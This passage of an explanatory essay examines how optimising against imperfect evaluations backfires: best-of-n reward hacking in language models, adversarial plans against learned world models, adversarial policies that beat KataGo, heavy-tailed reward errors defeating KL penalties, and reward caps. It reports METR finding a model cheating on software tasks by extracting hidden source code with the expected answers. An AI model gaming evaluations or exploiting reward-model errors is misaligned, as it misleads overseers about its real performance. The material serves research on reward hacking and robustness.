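ε is the typical size of the reward model's errors on the language model's ordinary answers, and C is large if the language model seldom produces good answers. As n grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second term grows because the sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one.

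The √n follows from the same limit on probabilities that protects a quantilizer. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as before, so the average squared error of the answer it returns is at most n × ε². The average size of that error is at most the square root of this bound, ε × √n.

The best n grows in proportion to (C ÷ ε) to the power of two thirds. A reward model with errors one eighth as large can therefore support about four times as many answers. Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n does lose about as much as the second term in some cases, so the term is not just an artefact of the proof.

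Their alternative, a form of pessimistic planning, never chooses answers rated below a cutoff. For other answers, the chance of being chosen rises in proportion to how far the rating exceeds the cutoff. A separate setting controls how cautious the method is, so drawing more answers no longer means trusting the reward model more, and it does not weaken the method's guarantee. But the best amount of caution depends on ε and C, so the designers again need to know how large the errors are.

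Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with answers from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. They drew 8,192 answers to each problem and used four reward models.

| Size of reward model | Gain in accuracy with best-of-n (%) | Gain with the pessimistic method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 |
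| 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n did worse than taking a single answer, and the pessimistic method removed that loss. The pessimistic method brought no benefit with the two strongest reward models. The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of method, which is some of the clearest evidence that better evaluation helps even under a wide search.

But size was not the whole explanation. The reward models also came from different developers, and on harder mathematics problems the 3-billion-parameter model did much better than the 7-billion-parameter one. The comparison also slightly favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues report its results at the best level of caution they found.

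In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) looked for the point where a larger sample starts to hurt. They state a theorem that, for any bounded measure of quality, the average true quality has at most one turning point as the sample size n grows. It could then rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the running example, it falls and then rises.

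The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose the lower half of answers by rating are good, those between the 50th and 99th percentiles are bad, those between the 99th and 99.99th are good, and the rest are bad. The chance of returning a good answer is 51% with one sample, 10% with ten, 92% with 300 and almost zero with 100,000. The claim holds if quality rises and falls at most once as the rating increases. Developers cannot be sure of this in advance, and a method that looks for a single turning point could settle on the wrong one.

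Khalaf and colleagues use such a method to set n, or to set the temperature of a softmax over the sampled answers. In one experiment, they made a reward model misleading only for its top-rated 5% of answers. With about 50 or more samples, a well-chosen temperature gave about 10% more true reward than taking the top-rated answer. In another experiment, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one. Where true reward under best-of-n had peaked and then fallen, the softmax kept it at the peak. Where a reward model was misleading throughout, the best choice was to ignore it.

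Softmax made the agent in the running example do worse because that agent applied it to a million mostly mediocre plans. Here it chooses among a limited number of answers from a language model that is already fairly good. The method also needs true quality scores for some answers, at least once, to find the right setting, so people cannot use it if they cannot judge quality reliably.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) again found that the accuracy of best-of-n on GSM8K rose and then fell as the sample grew. With the paper's own form of pessimism, accuracy kept improving. So drawing more answers need not reduce accuracy, but every method that removed the decline relied less on the highest ratings.

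### Planning with a learned world model

The errors can also be in an agent's predictions. Some robots plan with a *latent world model*, which predicts how a sequence of actions would change the features that a vision network extracts from images. The planner keeps revising the actions until the model predicts that they will reach the goal.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) found that with the standard planner, longer planning made the model more confident and the plan worse. The paper tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, because the planner had replaced the earlier plan with one that the model wrongly rated higher.

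Gradient-based planners follow the model even more closely, because they adjust the actions in whichever direction the model predicts will help. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that the model has usually learned from expert demonstrations, but nothing keeps the planner's actions similar to an expert's. The planner therefore moves into situations that the model has rarely or never seen, where even small errors accumulate as the model predicts further ahead. The paper proposes training the model on the action sequences that the planner produces, so that the model learns about these situations.

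Another option is to check the finished plan. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* reports that scores based on the model's prediction do not distinguish bad plans from genuine ones, because the planner has already optimised that prediction to look successful. It proposes checking the plan against its own prediction, without retraining the model.

In the running example, a second rating with independent errors exposes the top-rated plan about nine times in ten. If the agent takes a familiar plan whenever the second rating is 5 or lower, its average rises from 2.2 to about 4.8.

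But if the agent responds to a failed check by trying the next plan on its list, it will find one that passes after about a dozen tries. That plan is worth about 2.6 on average. Because the agent keeps searching until a plan passes, it selects for errors in the check as well. It gets most of the benefit only if it stops searching after the first failed check.

### How much search protected Go programs

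In the board game Go, extra search can correct evaluation errors instead of exploiting them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. It also searches through possible continuations before each move. Because the rules of Go are known exactly, this search can reveal that a position the network rates highly is about to be lost. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before a move.

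Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. The attacking program is otherwise so weak that human amateurs beat it.

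Without search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games. With 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it still lost 97%. Increasing the search about 2,400-fold, to ten million visits per move, reduced its losses to 72%, but a single move with that much search can take more than an hour on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes a program more robust but will not fully protect it by itself.

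KataGo's developers then began training it on examples of the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they built a new Go program around a *vision transformer*, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. They trained new attackers against all three defended programs.

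| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo trained on examples of the attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
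| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

(The figures for one million and ten million visits come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance.)

Against one attacker, an eightfold increase in search reduced the defended program's losses from 81% to 4%. But another attacker won 42% of its games even when the program searched sixteen times more than that. The protection search gives therefore depends on which error an opponent has found.

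Training on known attacks had a similar limit. Making KataGo resist a particular attacker took little computing power, but new attackers soon found variations on the ring, sometimes with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. Human players handle these variations easily. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular examples without learning the general idea.

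The Go results don't show that a capable planner will find such errors on its own. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in the three years since KataGo's release, although many enthusiasts and professionals used the program. The weakness did serious damage only after somebody built an opponent to look for it. That fits the view that a planner rarely comes across its worst errors unless something is searching for them. The results also show that a planner can be far better than any human at its task and still fail to detect these errors.

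### Exploiting somebody else's score

More capable systems also exploit the scores that others give them. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated how long a software task can be before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes only half of such tasks. Measured by the time a skilled person would need, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure robust. Its examples of cheating include extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

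Such cheating is evidence that a capable system can find errors in an outside evaluation, but it does not mean the system has misjudged its own plan. If the system's goal is a high score, it has correctly predicted that copying the answer will produce one, and better planning will make it better at cheating. Turner predicted this behaviour for evaluation-child, but his claim that capability protects an agent is about value-child.

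The robots that plan with world models are closer to value-child, because they fail to reach the goal they were planning for. But their planners cannot check whether the model is reliable in the situations they are exploring, or decide to search less. Best-of-n cannot do so either, because it only returns the highest-rated answer. KataGo's operators set how much it searches. A direct test of Turner's claim would need an agent that has its own goal, knows something about where its evaluation is unreliable, and can choose how to search for plans.

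## How large can evaluation errors grow, and does a cap contain them?

An agent that chooses how to search still needs to know how wrong its evaluations can be. So far, the running example has assumed that errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. An error of 20 would then practically never occur, even among a million plans. But some quantities, such as financial returns, take extreme values far more often than they would if they were normally distributed.

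A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, like the normal distribution.

### When a higher score means less

Suppose the errors on the unfamiliar plans still average 0 and still have a standard deviation of 2, but the probability density of an error x is now

16 ÷ (π × (4 + x²)²)

This is a stretched form of Student's t distribution. For large x, the chance of an error above x is about 1.7 ÷ x³, so errors above 20 are only about eight times rarer than errors above 10. The true values are distributed as before. A Bayesian agent that knows both distributions arrives at these posterior means:

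| Evaluation | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| 10.9 | 2.2 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.04 |

A higher evaluation always means a better plan on average if the errors are normally distributed. With heavy-tailed errors, the agent's estimate of a plan's true value peaks at about 0.9, for plans rated around 3.5, and then falls towards 0 as the rating increases.

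A plan rated 10.9 could be worth 2.2 with an error of 8.7, or worth 0 with an error of 10.9. Plans worth 2.2 are about 11 times rarer than plans worth 0. Under the normal distribution, an error of 8.7 is about 220 times as likely as one of 10.9, so the first explanation is much more probable. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, the smaller error is only 2.4 times as likely, so the second explanation is more probable.

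The highest rating among the million unfamiliar plans now averages about 160, but the plan with that rating is worth about 0.03. Searching a thousand times as many plans raises the top rating roughly tenfold, whereas with normal errors it raised the top rating by only half. The Bayesian agent disregards these high ratings and takes a familiar plan worth 5. But an agent that has the right standard deviation and wrongly assumes a normal distribution will shrink 160 to 32 and take the overrated plan. A hundred trials would have only about a 1 in 25 chance of revealing an error larger than 20.

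### When selection harms the goal

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model a measure as the goal plus an error, and suppose that somebody keeps only the options with the highest measure. They work out how the outcome depends on the distributions of the goal and the error. They assume that the error is independent of the goal, except in their worst case. Some of their distributions follow a *power law*, meaning that the chance of exceeding x shrinks like a power of x, as in the example above.

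| Goal | Error | What happens to the goal as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | It keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | It rises, then stays level |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | It rises, then falls back to its unselected average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | It keeps rising, and the measure becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | It rises, then falls |

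El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when further selection becomes useless and *strong* when it becomes harmful. In the strong case, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top options, even though the error is independent of the goal. This can happen with the heavy-tailed errors above, where errors larger than some large x average about 1.5x. A plan worth 1 needs an error of at least 99 to reach a rating of 100, and such plans have an average rating of 149.5. A plan worth 0 needs an error of at least 100, and such plans average 150. The worse plan gets the higher average rating because raising the required error by 1 raises the average error by about 1.5.

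They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that if the goal and the measure have an overall correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of about 0.99995. The rule was derived for a bounded goal and a power-law error, and their own results show that it does not always hold. In one of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, selection does no harm until it narrows to about one option in four million.

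If errors are independent of the goal, the harm is limited, because selection ends up no worse than a random pick. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this limit disappears if the size of the extreme errors depends on how well an option meets the goal. In their construction, the error has an average of zero and the same variance for good and bad options alike, but its tail is thickest for the worst options. Stricter selection then favours ever worse options, and their average value on the goal falls without limit. So knowing the average and variance of its errors for every kind of plan does not let an agent rule out a disaster.

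### Penalties for straying from a reference policy

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually penalise it for moving away from a *reference policy*, which is the model as it was before this training. They maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model should be fairly accurate for answers like those the reference policy gives, so the penalty is meant to keep the language model where its scores are reliable.

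*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty can fail completely when rewards are heavy-tailed. A policy can raise its average reward by very occasionally giving answers with enormous rewards. If ratings have the same heavy tail as in the running example, those above 1,000 average about 1,500. A policy that gives such an answer once in every 150 raises its average rating by 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.09. If it instead gives an answer rated above a million once in every 150,000, the average rises by the same amount at a divergence of only 0.0002. With normally distributed ratings of the same variance, raising the average by 10 requires a divergence of at least 10.

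A policy can achieve any average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference policy by using rarer and higher ratings. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy has almost the same average quality as the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* for reward growing without limit while quality does not improve. Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them.

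They also prove that if quality and error are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the average quality grow without limit. In the running example with normal errors, the best policy for a given β has an average quality of 1 ÷ β and an average error of 4 ÷ β. Four fifths of the reward is still error, but the rest is real improvement.

Independence between errors and true values matters as much as light tails. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where true values follow a standard normal distribution, plans worth between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero for every true value. But as the required rating rises, almost all the plans that reach it are mediocre ones with large errors. The paper gives 0 as the limit of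 their average true value, but it should be 1, because a plan worth 1 needs a smaller error to pass than a plan worth 0. Either way, a more thorough search eventually stops finding better plans.

A different penalty can close the loophole for heavy-tailed rewards. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose the Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalises making a rare answer much more likely. For the two policies that each gained 10, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 10 and 17, so the policy that goes further into the tail now gets the larger penalty instead of the smaller one. They prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a limit on this divergence also limits the proxy reward a policy can gain. The guarantee doesn't directly cover the quality of the answers, so they may still be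 bad.

### The tails of real reward models

Any threat to current training depends on the errors of actual reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The ratings mostly looked normally distributed. The larger model's ratings of random text were ambiguous, but language models don't produce random text.

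Sampling seldom reaches the extremes, so the researchers also used a search method from jailbreak research to look for text that the larger model would overrate. The highest-scoring text it found was only about two or three points above the chat model's average. A chat model that produced this text 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Best-of-n would need about 1.7 million answers to reach the same divergence and would gain far more reward.

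These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but do not prove it. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and Kwa and colleagues expect that future sources of reward may have heavier tails. Light tails also do not explain why reward models work as well as they do. Gao and colleagues found that quality declines under strong optimisation, which would not happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality, with answers that exploit the reward model also tending to be bad ones. It is unclear how much dependence training can tolerate. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the question of when optimising a proxy remains safe as one of the most important open problems in the field.

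### Why a cap can help in training

A bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed, so it rules out catastrophic Goodhart. When training includes a KL penalty with weight β, a bounded reward also limits how far the best policy can move from the reference policy. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no change of policy can raise the expected reward by more than 1, so the best policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 1 ÷ β. This limit can be very loose, for example 200 when β is 0.005.

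Squashing a maximiser's evaluations doesn't change which plan it picks, but training works with averages over many sampled answers. Suppose one policy always gives answers rated 3, while another gives answers rated 1, except that one in a hundred is wrongly rated 1,000. Their average ratings are 3 and about 11, so training favours the second. If each rating first passes through the S-shaped curve 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(rating − 1))), which stays between 0 and 1, the averages become 0.88 and 0.505, and training favours the first. The policy corresponds to a plan and its answers to outcomes, so the curve acts on each outcome before the agent averages.

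Kwa and colleagues point out that the KL penalty can make matters worse if developers bound the average reward instead of each individual reward. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get nearly the full bounded reward with almost no divergence. Real improvement would require a larger divergence, which would raise the penalty while adding almost no reward.

The size of rewards also affects each step of training. A common method, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Training makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. Consider four answers rated 1, 2, 3 and 30, where the 30 is a mistake:

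| Rating | Difference from the group average | The same after the S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | −0.28 |
| 2 | −7 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −6 | 0.10 |
| 30 (mistaken) | 21 | 0.22 |

Without the curve, training discourages the good answer rated 3 almost as strongly as the poor one rated 1. Adding the curve makes training encourage the good answer, though still less than it encourages the mistaken one.

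Zhang and colleagues tested the opposite change by raising the size of each reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign, which stretches the extremes but preserves the ranking. Training with a KL penalty became unstable, and higher proxy rewards no longer reliably corresponded to higher scores from a stronger reward model. Higher-order Rényi penalties gave smoother results.

### Testing bounded rewards

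Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report the main experiments on caps in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. One reason is that very high scores from a reward model are poor evidence of quality. Another is that very large rewards make it harder to train the *critic*, a second network that many training methods use to predict future rewards. Bad predictions from the critic lead to erratic changes in the language model.

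Their method, Preference as Reward, takes the reward model's score for an answer, subtracts its score for a reference policy's answer, and applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. An answer that scores the same as the reference answer gets 0.5, one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, and one that scores 10 points higher gets 0.99995. Because reward models usually learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, this number is the model's implied probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference answer.

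Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, for one pass through the data. Another language model then judged its answers against those of the model they had started from. The win rates below include a correction for length, because judges tend to favour long answers.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate against the starting model | Score on the MT-Bench test (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
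| Starting model | 50% | 4.6 |
| None | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 1.3 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 48% | 4.8 |
| Reward model averaged from five others | 61% | 4.7 |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest rewards so far | 67% | 4.9 |
| Preference as Reward | 71% | 5.1 |

Without any mitigation, training badly degraded the language model. It answered one request for help with a presentation with a string of nearly meaningless technical and aerospace terms. Clipping also bounds the reward, but it did no better. A likely reason is that its limits followed the running mean, so they rose whenever the language model found a way to score higher. A fixed ceiling reduced reward hacking, and a lower ceiling reduced it more. After a second pass through the data, Preference as Reward kept its high win rate, while the win rates of the rescaled reward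 and the averaged reward model fell.

Results with other models and training methods were less uniform. With PPO, which uses a critic, Fu and colleagues found that training without the sigmoid collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, and that the sigmoid prevented this. On Qwen3-4B-Base, training didn't collapse without the sigmoid, and adding it made little difference. The benefit was also smaller with GRPO, which compares answers within a group and has no critic. Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% without the sigmoid, and it also declined with the sigmoid, ending near 62%. On Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO did slightly better without the sigmoid, at 84% against 81%.

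This pattern supports their view that much of the benefit comes from a more stable critic. The sigmoid did little to improve the best model produced at any point in training. Its main advantage was that quality stayed high for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training. All the tests used dialogue. Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from people's preferences without a separate reward model, often did as well or better.

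Bounds can also remove information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. If its designers clip the reward, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Researchers clip each change in score to between −1 and 1 for many Atari games without apparent harm, but the score in those games was only a stand-in for what they wanted.

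### What remains under the cap

A bound limits how much one mistaken score can add to an average, but a policy that usually gives overrated answers can still get nearly the full reward. In the earlier comparison, a policy that gave the answer rated 1,000 one time in a hundred lost to one that reliably gave answers rated 3. If the first policy learns to give its answer every time, its average after the curve is 1, which beats the reliable policy's 0.88. Fu and colleagues found that once the reward model's preference for an answer rose above about 0.8, it stopped tracking real win rates, but the sigmoid still rewards an answer at 0.95 more than one at 0.85.

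Developers also cannot detect the problem by checking how often the reward model prefers the new answers. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the reward model scores a best-of-n answer above an ordinary one with probability n ÷ (n + 1). With 1,000 answers, that probability is 99.9%, even if the model's scores are pure noise.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, studied best-of-n with all rewards scaled between 0 and 1. Despite this cap, accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice questions typically rose and then fell as the sample grew towards 1,024 answers. With bounded rewards, Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" to mean that many answers crowd near the maximum. Their analysis favours cautious selection in that case and bolder selection when highly rated answers are rare. Their method therefore estimates the crowding for each question and selects more cautiously when crowding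 is greater. It was more accurate than a fixed pessimistic method and avoided the later decline of best-of-n. The estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 answers. Because it uses only the ratings, it also can't distinguish crowding caused by an easy question from crowding caused by a reward model that overrates many bad answers.

In the running example, a cap of 5 with random tie-breaking lowered the average true value when the errors were normal, but it raises the average when they are heavy-tailed:

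| Errors on the unfamiliar plans | Unfamiliar plans with the top score | Average true value without the cap | Average true value with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | about 12,700 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Heavy-tailed | about 14,000 | 0.03 | 0.6 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, the highest ratings are almost entirely error, so the agent does better when a cap removes them. But about 14,000 unfamiliar plans still tie with the ten familiar ones for the top score, and the agent gets far less than the 5 it could have had for certain.
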